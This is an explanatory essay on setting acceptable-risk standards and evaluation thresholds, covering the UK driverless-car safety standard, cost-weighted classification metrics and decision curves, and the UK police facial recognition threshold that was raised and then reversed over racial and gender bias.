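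### "Careful and competent human drivers"

Developers of general-purpose AI models largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but makers of driverless cars in Great Britain will have to meet a standard based in statute. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally", and "safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard". The Act narrows this down by requiring a statement of safety principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that they make the roads safer.

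Careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes. It is a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. It is also a different standard from reducing total crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes per 100 million miles, and the careful and competent ones among them have 60. A driverless fleet with 80 crashes over that distance would beat the average driver, and would reduce total crashes if it replaced typical human driving mile for mile, but it would still fall short of the careful and competent driver.

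A fleet with 60 crashes per 100 million miles would match the careful driver but might still make the roads more dangerous. If the cars were so cheap and convenient that they drove 200 million miles while replacing only 100 million miles of human driving, they would have 120 crashes and prevent 100. A fleet could therefore meet either of Parliament's two aims without meeting the other.

The wording followed a long disagreement about how safe the vehicles should be. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had consulted on three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they could not agree on a standard. In 2022 the Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the transport secretary,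 who would have to publish a standard. When the government at the time proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

After the Act passed, the department called for evidence between June and September 2025. Its summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. The organisations included 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups. Several respondents nevertheless questioned whether the vehicles would recognise wheelchair users or people with guide dogs. Some thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for machines that never get tired, and that it implied accepting the present number of deaths. Others thought a higher standard would slow deployment and delay its benefits. The department also commissioned six public workshops,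 where people moderately supported the benchmark, and more readily once they understood that it was higher than average driving.

The Department for Transport's draft of 17 June 2026 sets the safety level at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest that the Act allows. The department argues that nobody has a measurable definition of anything higher, and that draft international rules use the same standard. The draft's ten principles mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and taking care around pedestrians and cyclists. Under one principle, manufacturers should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users, which seems to allow a proportionate increase.

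The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it, partly because British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met it. If careful drivers had one serious crash every 10 million miles, they would complete a million-mile trial without one about 90% of the time, so a clean record over that distance would be very weak evidence of a vehicle's safety. A fleet no safer than those drivers would still have about a 5% chance of covering 30 million miles without a serious crash.

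But judging behaviour requires the assumption, which the department states openly, that a fleet will be as safe as a careful and competent driver if each vehicle behaves like one. Only crash data can confirm this, and most of the data will come after authorisation. The department reads Waymo's results as evidence of doing better than the average driver, so they do not confirm the assumption either. The draft asks for comparisons with British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Someone will have to decide which human crashes to leave out of these comparisons, and the more they leave out, the harder the standard becomes to meet.

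ITS UK, a trade body for transport technology, supports the draft safety principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final statement would come before it in 2027, so the principles are still a draft in late 2026. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses approve the principles.

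Passenger services in London may start sooner, because they can run under a separate government permit that needs Transport for London's consent. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee reported that Transport for London had promised guidance on how it would decide but had given no date, although companies were already testing their cars on London's streets.

### Fixing criteria before anyone sees the results

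Someone who has seen the results can usually find a criterion that the system meets. Suppose a system is no better than current practice, and a team compares the two in ten ways, using different metrics and groups of people. If each comparison has a 5% chance of favouring the system by luck, and the comparisons are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The team could then report only that comparison without saying anything false. The chance is lower if the comparisons are related, but most teams could try more than ten, which would raise it.

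Fixing criteria early also improves the discussion between stakeholders. Before a test, a vendor and a patients' group have to discuss how much a missed case matters. Once the results are in, both know which answer would let the system pass, and either will find it hard to change its mind.

The objection is that people often don't know what they want until they see something. The Brazilian project is good evidence of this, since people who could not describe a useful set of categories in advance could still reject a bad one on sight. During an interview, the government director looked at a table of results and asked whether each proposal could have only one tag, which matters a lot when almost every proposal involves several policies. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that experiments and their outputs are a way to discover requirements, and suggest that teams record each new requirement in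 the report of the experiment that revealed it. They also recommend that teams agree early on how experts will review a sample, on an explicit acceptance threshold, and on a plan for evaluation in use.

Teams can revise criteria after seeing outputs and still fix them before testing if they use different cases for each step. For example, stakeholders could look at the outputs for 500 proposals, change their minds as often as they like, and then write down the criteria before the team tests the system on another 500 that nobody has looked at. If someone wants to change a criterion after that, the team should publish the results under both the old and new versions, along with the reason for the change. A change that turns a fail into a pass deserves particular suspicion and, ideally, a new test on fresh cases.

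Some problems will appear only after launch, as the crime-forecasting team discovered, so whoever sets the criteria also needs a way to revise them. The 2024 Act lets the transport secretary replace the safety principles after a new consultation. The replacement takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects, whereas both Houses must approve the first version. This makes it easier to raise the standard if driverless cars turn out to be capable of more. A minister under pressure from manufacturers could use the same procedure to weaken the principles, though the new version would still have to serve the Act's two aims.

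## Putting a price on each kind of error and setting the threshold

Stakeholders who want to fix their criteria in advance can start by choosing the error-cost ratio k, the number of false positives they consider as bad as one false negative. They can then use simple algebra to calculate the threshold and work out which of two systems to prefer. People who skip this step and pick a familiar metric usually adopt an assumption about k anyway, because most metrics have one built in.

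### From costs to a threshold

Let a false positive cost c and a false negative cost 1 − c, so that the two costs add up to one. Only their ratio, k = (1 − c)/c, affects the decision. Solving for c gives c = 1/(1 + k).

Suppose a calibrated system gives someone a score of p, which means that the person has the condition with probability p.

- Flagging this person is a mistake only if the person is healthy, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost is c(1 − p).
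- Not flagging is a mistake only if the person has the condition, which has probability p. The expected cost is (1 − c)p.

Flagging costs less when c(1 − p) < (1 − c)p. Multiplying out gives c − cp < p − cp, and cancelling cp leaves c < p, so staff should flag everyone who scores above c. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use calculus to prove the same result for a whole population. Their cost model goes back to a 1922 paper on weather warnings. The base rate does not appear in the threshold because a calibrated score already reflects it.

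The clinic that follows up with surgery and flags people above 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. The one that follows up with a blood test and flags people above 0.05 treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 10% corresponds to k = 9, not 10, because out of every ten people at that risk, one has the condition and the other nine are false alarms.

The harm of an error is the difference between two outcomes for the same person. For a false positive, it is whatever a healthy person loses by being flagged, and for a false negative, it is whatever an ill person would have gained. Both depend on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of the people who take it a side effect as bad as a heart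 attack. For someone with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the same values would give a threshold of 5%.

### Settings A and B

If one missed case counts as much as k false positives, the screening system's errors total 950 + 50k at setting A and 190 + 200k at setting B. A has the lower total when 150k is more than 760, or when k is above about 5.07. The health official who lowered k from ten to four after learning about the biopsy should therefore switch from A to B.

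The break-even point is easier to see by looking at the 910 people whom A flags and B does not. Of these, 150, or 16.5%, have the condition, so flagging them is worthwhile for anyone whose c is below 16.5%, or equivalently whose k is above 5.07. People therefore don't always need to agree on k. Someone who sets it at 6 and someone who sets it at 60 disagree widely about how bad a missed case is, but both should choose A.

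Medical researchers usually present such comparisons as net benefit, which counts in true positives instead. With n people assessed:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (1/k) × (false positives / n)

Vickers and colleagues compare this to the profit of a merchant who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars, with k as the exchange rate.

| | Net benefit at k = 10 | Net benefit at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
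| Setting A | 0.0355 | −0.0025 |
| Setting B | 0.0281 | 0.0205 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | −0.0450 | −0.4250 |

At k = 10, using A is as good as finding 355 cases among the 10,000 people with no false alarms. A perfect system would find all 500, so the highest possible net benefit is the base rate, 0.05.

At k = 2, A's 450 true positives are worth 900 false positives, but A produces 950, so its net benefit is negative. Flagging nobody would give a net benefit of zero, so the programme would do better to flag nobody than to use A. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, points out that net benefit is positive only if precision is higher than the threshold c. At k = 2, c is 33.3%, and A's precision is 32.1%. A's net benefit is negative because its threshold is too low for someone who weighs the errors this way. B's higher threshold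 gives a positive net benefit.

By Hoessly's corresponding check, the system is better than flagging everyone only if the share of unflagged people who have the condition is below c. Under A, 50 of the 8,600 unflagged people have it, or about 0.6%, so flagging everyone would beat A only for someone who thought a missed case more than 171 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Costs built into common metrics

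Ranking systems by accuracy sets c at one half and k at 1. At that ratio A's errors are equivalent to 1,000 false positives and B's to 390, which is why B had the higher accuracy. Flores and colleagues object that in criminal sentencing this treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. A team that chooses a threshold of 10% and then reports accuracy may not notice that it has contradicted itself, since the threshold implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false positive and accuracy implies that the two are equally bad.

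The Brier score has a less obvious connection to costs. It is the average squared difference between a person's score and what turned out to be true, with 1 for people who have the condition and 0 for people who don't, so lower is better. Take someone who is ill and has a score of 0.3. Every user with a threshold above 0.3 will miss this person, at a cost of 1 − c. If c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average cost is 0.245, which is half the squared error of 0.49. The same relation holds for healthy people, so the Brier score is twice the average cost over all possible values of c. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two when they state this theorem, but their proof includes it.)

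Half of those values of c are above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a missed case. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that the Brier score therefore gives weight to values that no clinician would find plausible. Logarithmic loss also averages over every value of c, but gives more weight to the extreme ones.

The third common metric is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. It depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged. But as Vickers and colleagues point out, a man with a 40% risk of cancer would then hear that his risk was 4%.

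The ROC area includes an assumption about the costs of errors, although Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, grants that it has the appeal of needing "no subjective input from the user". Flores and colleagues set out his result that, for a calibrated model, the ROC area is a rescaled average of the cost of the model's errors over many values of c, with each value weighted by how many people receive that score. Suppose one model scores nearly everyone between 0.01 and 0.1, and another scores nearly everyone between 0.3 and 0.7. The average for the first model mostly covers values of k from 9 to 99, and the average for the second covers values from about 0.4 to 2.3. A hospital that compares the two by ROC area is therefore weighting missed cases differently for each model, and the weights come from the models' scores rather than from anyone's judgment. Hand and Anagnostopoulos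 (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, call this "fundamentally incoherent". Their alternative, the H measure, lets the researcher choose one distribution of cost ratios and apply it to every model.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the ROC area does have a coherent meaning. A related paper, *Threshold choice methods*, suggests what that meaning may be. If costs are spread evenly and users set their threshold at c, the average loss gives the Brier score. If they instead adjust the threshold to flag a certain share of people, it gives the ROC area. The ROC area therefore suits ranking under a quota whose size the evaluator does not yet know. An evaluator who already knows the quota, as in the tax example, can count the errors found within it. A clinic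 that can refer every patient who needs it has no quota, so the ROC area is the wrong measure for its purposes.

### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and CHIL (health) conferences. Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 78.8% reported the area under the ROC curve and 33.6% reported accuracy. Measures such as the Brier score and logarithmic loss appeared in fewer than 15%.

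The researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand, though they found the model's reading of accuracy and ROC area reliable. They also argue that most decisions in these papers are independent of one another, with no quota, so ROC area does not suit them. The evidence for this is weaker, since it comes from a second language model's reading, which they left out of their summary because the question needed more complex reasoning. Judging by accuracy probably does less harm when a paper compares training methods than when a hospital chooses which system to buy.

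They propose averaging costs only over the range people find plausible. Doctors disagree, for example, about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before she takes the preventive drug tamoxifen. Suggested thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%, which correspond to k of about 59 and 32. To calculate the restricted Brier score, an evaluator raises every score below 1.66% to 1.66% and lowers every score above 3% to 3%. A score of 30% then counts the same as one of 4%, because everyone in the debate would offer treatment at either. The evaluator works out the squared error as usual, subtracts the part that even a perfect model would incur after this adjustment, and divides by the width of the range.

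The researchers compared four models on data from a US breast cancer screening consortium. One, which they had adjusted during training to a threshold of 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When the score was restricted to the range from 1.66% to 3%, the same model did best, scoring about 18% lower than the rest. A hospital choosing by the ordinary score would have rejected the model that best suited its decision. But the restricted score ignores how wrong the model's risk estimates are outside that range, so a doctor could not safely use this model to tell a woman her risk.

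### Decision curves

Evaluators can also show the net benefit at every plausible threshold instead of averaging. Vickers and Elkin introduced this method, decision curve analysis, in 2006. An evaluator first asks which action the score should trigger and what range of thresholds is reasonable for it. At each threshold in that range, the evaluator flags everyone who scores above it and calculates net benefit using the corresponding k. The resulting graph has a line for each system, one for flagging everyone and one for flagging nobody. If one system's line is highest across the whole range, people can agree on that system without agreeing on k.

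*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A threshold of 5% implies that missing a malignant tumour is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary extensive operation, while 40% implies that it is only one and a half times as bad.

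Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had malignant tumours. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 of them and wrongly flagged 164 women with benign tumours. Its net benefit was therefore 414/894 − (1/9) × 164/894, or 0.443. Giving all 894 women the extensive operation would have a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary extensive operation without missing any more cancers. ADNEX also had a higher net benefit than both default policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so clinicians at either end of that range have reason to use it.

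Researchers sometimes infer from these graphs that a model is most useful at the threshold where its net benefit is highest. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) does this for its own model, whose net benefit was best at a threshold of about 0.5. But each point on the curve assumes a different k, and a high point at 0.5 does not justify treating a missed metastasis as no worse than a false alarm. Vickers and colleagues describe this as a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding, since the range of thresholds has to be set from the harms before anyone can judge the model. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* correctly fixes its range in advance, at 5% to 30%, and states that a missed cancer is then 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral to an expert at the low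 end and 2.33 times as bad at the high end.

Specialists disagree about whether decision curves need margins of error. Vickers and colleagues say they usually don't, because someone choosing between two bus routes should take the one that has been faster on average, even if the difference might be due to chance. Hoessly advises showing the uncertainty. The bus argument works when someone has to choose today and loses nothing by switching. A hospital that could collect another year of data before replacing its current procedure has good reason to want the margins of error.

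### The guidance in *The Lancet Digital Health*

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, a revised version of Van Calster and colleagues' paper, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. It gives guidance for testing medical models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, and assesses 32 measures against two standards. The first is that a measure should be "proper", meaning that no model has a better expected score than one that gives the correct probabilities. The second is that it should either describe only statistical performance or correctly account for how serious each kind of error is. Seventeen measures meet both standards, 14 meet one, and only the F1 score meets neither.

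The guidance recommends always reporting four things:

- the area under the ROC curve;
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with how often the outcome occurred;
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve;
- a plot of the scores of people with the condition and people without it.

Van Calster and colleagues advise against accuracy and F1, and the ADNEX example shows why. The model had underestimated risk, since 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, more women rose above the 10% threshold. Based on the published rates, the model then found about 13 more cancers and wrongly flagged about 105 more women. If one cancer found counts as much as nine false alarms, 13 cancers justify up to 117 false alarms, so the correction helped slightly, and net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444. But accuracy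 fell from 79% to 69%, so a team relying on it would have rejected the correction.

The recommendation of the ROC area is compatible with Hand's criticism because they concern different uses of it. Van Calster and colleagues use it only to see how well a model separates ill people from healthy ones, which tells developers whether they need better predictors. They say no value of the ROC area is high enough to show that a model is useful.

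### People who would trade differently

The value of k varies between patients. In prostate screening, Vickers and colleagues contrast a man with school-age children, who wants to find any dangerous cancer early, with an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. If one system has the highest net benefit for both, their disagreement does not affect the choice. Otherwise, averaging the net benefit over everybody can give a result that depends on an assumption few people would notice.

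Suppose half the people in the screening programme put k at 3 and half put it at 10, and the system makes the same errors in both halves. Whether A or B is better depends on why their values of k differ. If they all dislike a false alarm equally but differ in how much they fear a missed case, the average harm per 10,000 people is equivalent to 1,275 false alarms under A and 1,490 under B, so A is better. If they all fear a missed case equally but differ in how much they dislike a false alarm, the average harm is equivalent to about 256 missed cases under A and 241 under B, so B is better.

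Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *The continuous net benefit*, concluding that an evaluator who knows how thresholds vary in a population must still find out how much is at stake for each person. Flores and colleagues' restricted score treats a missed case as equally bad for everyone. This may be reasonable when the outcome is death from the same cancer, but it is doubtful for statins, which Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues note are less effective in some groups.

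When doctors decide about one patient at a time, they can apply that patient's own threshold to a calibrated score instead of using the average. In the example, using B for the people who put k at 3 and A for those who put it at 10 works better than using either setting for everyone, under both assumptions. A programme that has to use one threshold for everybody can't do this, so it needs to ask people what they would trade and how much it matters to them.

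### Harms without an agreed price

As noted earlier, some people reject any exchange rate between a death and the efficiency of a health service. There is also a practical objection. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to a formula by Peirce, which takes the profit on true positives and subtracts the loss from false positives. The paper observes that in most applications nobody can measure either amount.

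Vickers and colleagues would answer that anyone who uses a score needs a threshold. If a model estimates a man's risk of cancer at 40% and nobody can say whether that is high enough to justify a biopsy, the model doesn't help anyone decide. By the same reasoning, managers who choose A are acting as if k were above 5.07, even if they refuse to name a figure. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the managers believe in an exchange rate. They may have chosen A because they think a screening programme has a duty to find most cases.

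Such a duty is easier to express as a minimum recall, such as 85%, than as the number of false alarms worth accepting for each extra case found. But the number of false alarms incurred for each extra case in meeting that minimum varies with the base rate. In the original programme, moving from B to A adds about five false alarms for each extra case found. If only 50 of the 10,000 people had the condition, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, it would add about 53. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues argue that a rule such as "at least 90% sensitivity" (another word for recall) has no basis in decision theory. Someone who believes in the duty could still accept 53 false alarms per extra case, but ought to see the figure first.

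Evaluators can help people who distrust a common scale by always printing the two error counts beside any combined figure. Readers can see the trade-off, and object to it, when they are shown "50 people missed and 950 false alarms" rather than only "net benefit 0.0355". Comparing systems across a wide range of k also helps, because if the same system is best at every value that anyone defends, nobody has to choose one.

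### Scores that are not calibrated

The threshold rule assumes that a score of p means a risk of p. If a system overestimates risk, staff will flag people whose real risk is below c, and Hoessly explains that this can be worse than flagging nobody. If it underestimates risk, staff will miss people whose real risk is above c, which can be worse than flagging everyone. Nam and colleagues compared two models for prostate biopsy, and according to *Decision curve analysis*, the one with the better ROC area (0.67 against 0.61) was miscalibrated. Vickers and colleagues report that a model in Nam's work did worse than a biopsy for every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

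In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out that a single threshold c does not require perfect calibration, as long as people who score above c have a real risk above c and people who score below it have a real risk below it. A hospital that will always use a threshold of 10% can therefore concentrate its checks on scores around 10%. If several values of k are possible, the scores have to be right across the whole corresponding range.

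A standard correction adjusts a score when the base rate changes. Suppose a score was calibrated where 5% of people had the condition, and a specialist clinic where 30% have it wants to use it. The clinic converts the score to odds, multiplies by 8.1 (the odds for 30% divided by the odds for 5%), and converts back. A score of 0.10 becomes about 0.48, so using the original score would badly underestimate the risk. The correction works only if people with the condition get a similar spread of scores in both places, and so do people without it. Referred patients may well have more advanced disease, in which case the clinic needs to recalibrate the score on its own patients, as Van Calster and colleagues did with ADNEX.

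A clinic could also skip calibration and use whichever threshold produced the lowest total cost in its own records, but that threshold can be unreliable. With k at 9, the rule gives a threshold of 10%, but the threshold with the lowest total cost for ADNEX in the sample of 894 women was 6% before recalibration and 15% after. Chance probably explains part of the gap, and it would have a larger effect in a smaller clinic's records. Some scores, such as the similarity scores that police use in face searches, are not probabilities, so the rule cannot give a threshold for them until someone has measured how often a match at each score is correct.

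## How a threshold was set and reversed in UK police face searches

Police forces across the UK share the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images, the photos officers take of people they detain. When investigators have a picture of someone they cannot identify, perhaps from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media, they can search the custody images for the same face. This is called retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live cameras that scan passers-by. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, supplies the software, made by the company Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 searches a month.

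The software scores each custody image for similarity to the suspect's photo and returns a ranked list of those above a threshold. A trained operator reviews the list and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it.

The threshold matters most when the suspect is not in the database. Some custody image will always be the closest match, so without a threshold the software would always return somebody, who in this case would be the wrong person. A high threshold lets the software return nobody, but it may also exclude the right person when the suspect's photo is poor.

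### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The researchers used photos of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and filled out the database with about 180,000 real custody images of roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. The database contained another photo of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

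With no threshold, the correct image came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The software is therefore very good at finding the closest face, at least with clear photos, but less good at detecting when that face belongs to somebody else. In the table, a false positive is a search that returns a candidate when the person is not in the database, and a true match is one that returns the right person when they are in it.

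| Person in the searched photo | False positives at 0.80 | At 0.85 | At 0.90 | True matches at 0.80 | At 0.85 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 0% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
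| Black men | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, true match rates hardly differ between groups, but false positive rates differ greatly. At 0.90 the false positives disappear, but the true match rates now differ, with the software finding 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects.

The combined figures for Black subjects also obscure a difference between women and men. Black women had by far the most false positives at a threshold of 0.80, while Black men had few false positives but the most missed matches at 0.90. At 0.80, the false positive rate was also much higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

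These rates may not carry over to real searches. The volunteers' photos were in focus and showed the whole face, unlike many CCTV stills. The police database is also about a hundred times as large as the test database, so lookalikes are more likely and false positives at the same threshold are probably more common. The disparity might be smaller, however. False candidates mostly come from the same group as the person in the searched photo, and the police database presumably holds far more White men than Black women, whereas the test database held equal numbers. The test is good evidence that the software treats groups differently, but weaker evidence of how many people this affects.

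### Three meanings of "equitable"

The laboratory counts a system as equitable if its performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant (meaning that chance could plausibly explain it), or if the variation is "inconsequential" for the people affected when police use the system. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. At a threshold of 0.90, false positives do not vary between groups, but true matches vary significantly.

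When a test relies on statistical significance, a system can pass more easily if testers recruit fewer people. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. The difference had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so it did not count as significant. With more volunteers and the same rates, it would have been significant. At 0.85, 1.2% of searches for Black women produced a false positive, compared with none for White people, but the laboratory considered the variation too small to assess as significant. The same difference could affect a lot of people over many thousands of searches.

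The laboratory's glossary defines "equitable" by whether the variation is inconsequential, which is closer to what the public would want to know. But someone has to judge which consequences matter. Evaluators would also need to know what happens after the software returns a candidate, and the laboratory did not include human review in its test.

### Who carries the burden

As the laboratory points out, the burden of a false match falls on people in the database, who may become suspects because they look like someone else. A Black woman whom police once arrested runs this risk whenever they search for another Black woman who looks like her. A false match does no direct harm to the person in the searched photo.

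Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the custody images include large numbers of people who were never charged with a crime. The High Court ruled in 2012 that police must delete unlawfully held custody images. Computer Weekly reports that Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, estimated in 2023 that the database still contained "probably several million" of them, which means that some people at risk of a false match should not be in the database.

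Missed matches mainly harm victims of crime. The gap in true matches at a threshold of 0.90 means police would be less likely to identify a Black suspect than a White one. This might benefit the suspects, but their victims would have reason to object.

The laboratory also tested how the mix of people police search for affects the results. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the false candidates at the top of the list. When the researchers adjusted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, the figure fell to 9%. They concluded that the mix of people in the searched photos can affect equitability more than bias in the algorithm does. That is true of the totals, but Black women account for only about 1% of arrests across the six groups in the figures they used, so their share of the false candidates is about nine times their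 share of the searches. White men account for 69% of arrests and 29% of the false candidates.

### The threshold goes up and comes back down

The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The reversal became public only when Wilding and Boffey described the council's documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

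According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced bias by race, age and gender. But the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed its decision the month after making it.

Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication in October. The Home Office published it on 4 December 2025 and opened a public consultation on facial recognition the same day. At the usual rate, forces would have run about 300,000 searches between the reversal and the report's publication.

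The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many genuine leads forces lost, because it counts searches that returned anyone, whether or not it was the right person. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.90 and real photos behaved like the laboratory's. The software would have kept about 92% of its correct matches. Even if all the remaining 14% of searches had returned the right person, only about 15% of searches could have done so before the change, and the other 41 percentage points would have been false leads. But real photos are often worse than the laboratory's, and a correct match from a blurred still could easily score below 0.90, so forces probably lost some genuine leads too. To find out how many, someone would have had to check how often the lost leads had identified the right person.

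The laboratory's figures also suggest that a middle setting was worth considering. In 1,000 searches where half the suspects are in the database, the software at 0.80 would miss five of those suspects and return false candidates in 13 or 14 searches. At 0.85 it would miss 13 and return false candidates in one search. At 0.90 it would miss about 40 and return no false candidates. Someone who considered a false lead as bad as a missed suspect would choose 0.85. To prefer 0.90, they would have to consider a false lead more than 27 times as bad. The numbers would be different with real photos and the full database, but police could have measured them before choosing between the old setting and the new one.

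### Public protection and human checks

The police case rests partly on the searches' results. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around fourteen days without the technology and typically minutes with it. It also describes the case of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police arrested him within 48 hours with the help of facial recognition on CCTV images, and he received a life sentence in 2021. Searches can also identify missing people and the dead. If a higher threshold removes leads like these, a dangerous person may stay free for longer and attack someone else.

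The Home Office also argues that the software does not make the decisions. The operator and the investigating officer must both review each match, and police treat the results as intelligence, which may justify further enquiries but is not evidence. The department holds that these checks protected the public from the bias even before anyone had measured it. After the test, police reissued their training and guidance. By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw.

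Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and doubted that it would survive legal scrutiny. Officers who follow up false matches also have less time for other work, he pointed out, so a search that returns more people is not necessarily more productive.

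Others objected to the secrecy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only about a week before the public did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, "despite regular engagement" with the Home Office and police bodies. She also acknowledged the technology's value and the steps taken to address the bias. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said meaningful oversight requires timely publication of relevant research.

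Keaney's complaint does not depend on which threshold was right. A regulator who had known in 2024 could have asked how many correct leads were lost, or requested a trial of a middle setting, while the decision was still open.

Human checks can also reduce the number of people wrongly suspected without reducing the relative disparity between groups. Suppose operators reject 95% of false candidates from every group. At 0.80, the test's false positive rate would fall from 9.9% to about 0.5% for Black women, and from 0.1% to 0.005% for White women, so the risk would still be about a hundred times as high for Black women. Checks reduce this disparity only if operators are better at spotting false candidates from the groups for whom the software makes more mistakes. They also have to do this with faces that the software has picked out from millions because they resemble the suspect.

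### What inspectors found

The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, to examine whether the bias had affected anyone. In 2025 the inspectorate had urged forces to make fuller use of these searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

The police inspectors' report of 11 November 2026 undermines the claim that human checks are a dependable safeguard. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the main findings on retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", and some did not make enough enquiries before acting on a potential match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results, which led to "inappropriate investigative action".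 The inspectors also found users uploading blurred photos and photos with several faces, and forces keeping custody images they should have deleted. They confirmed that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

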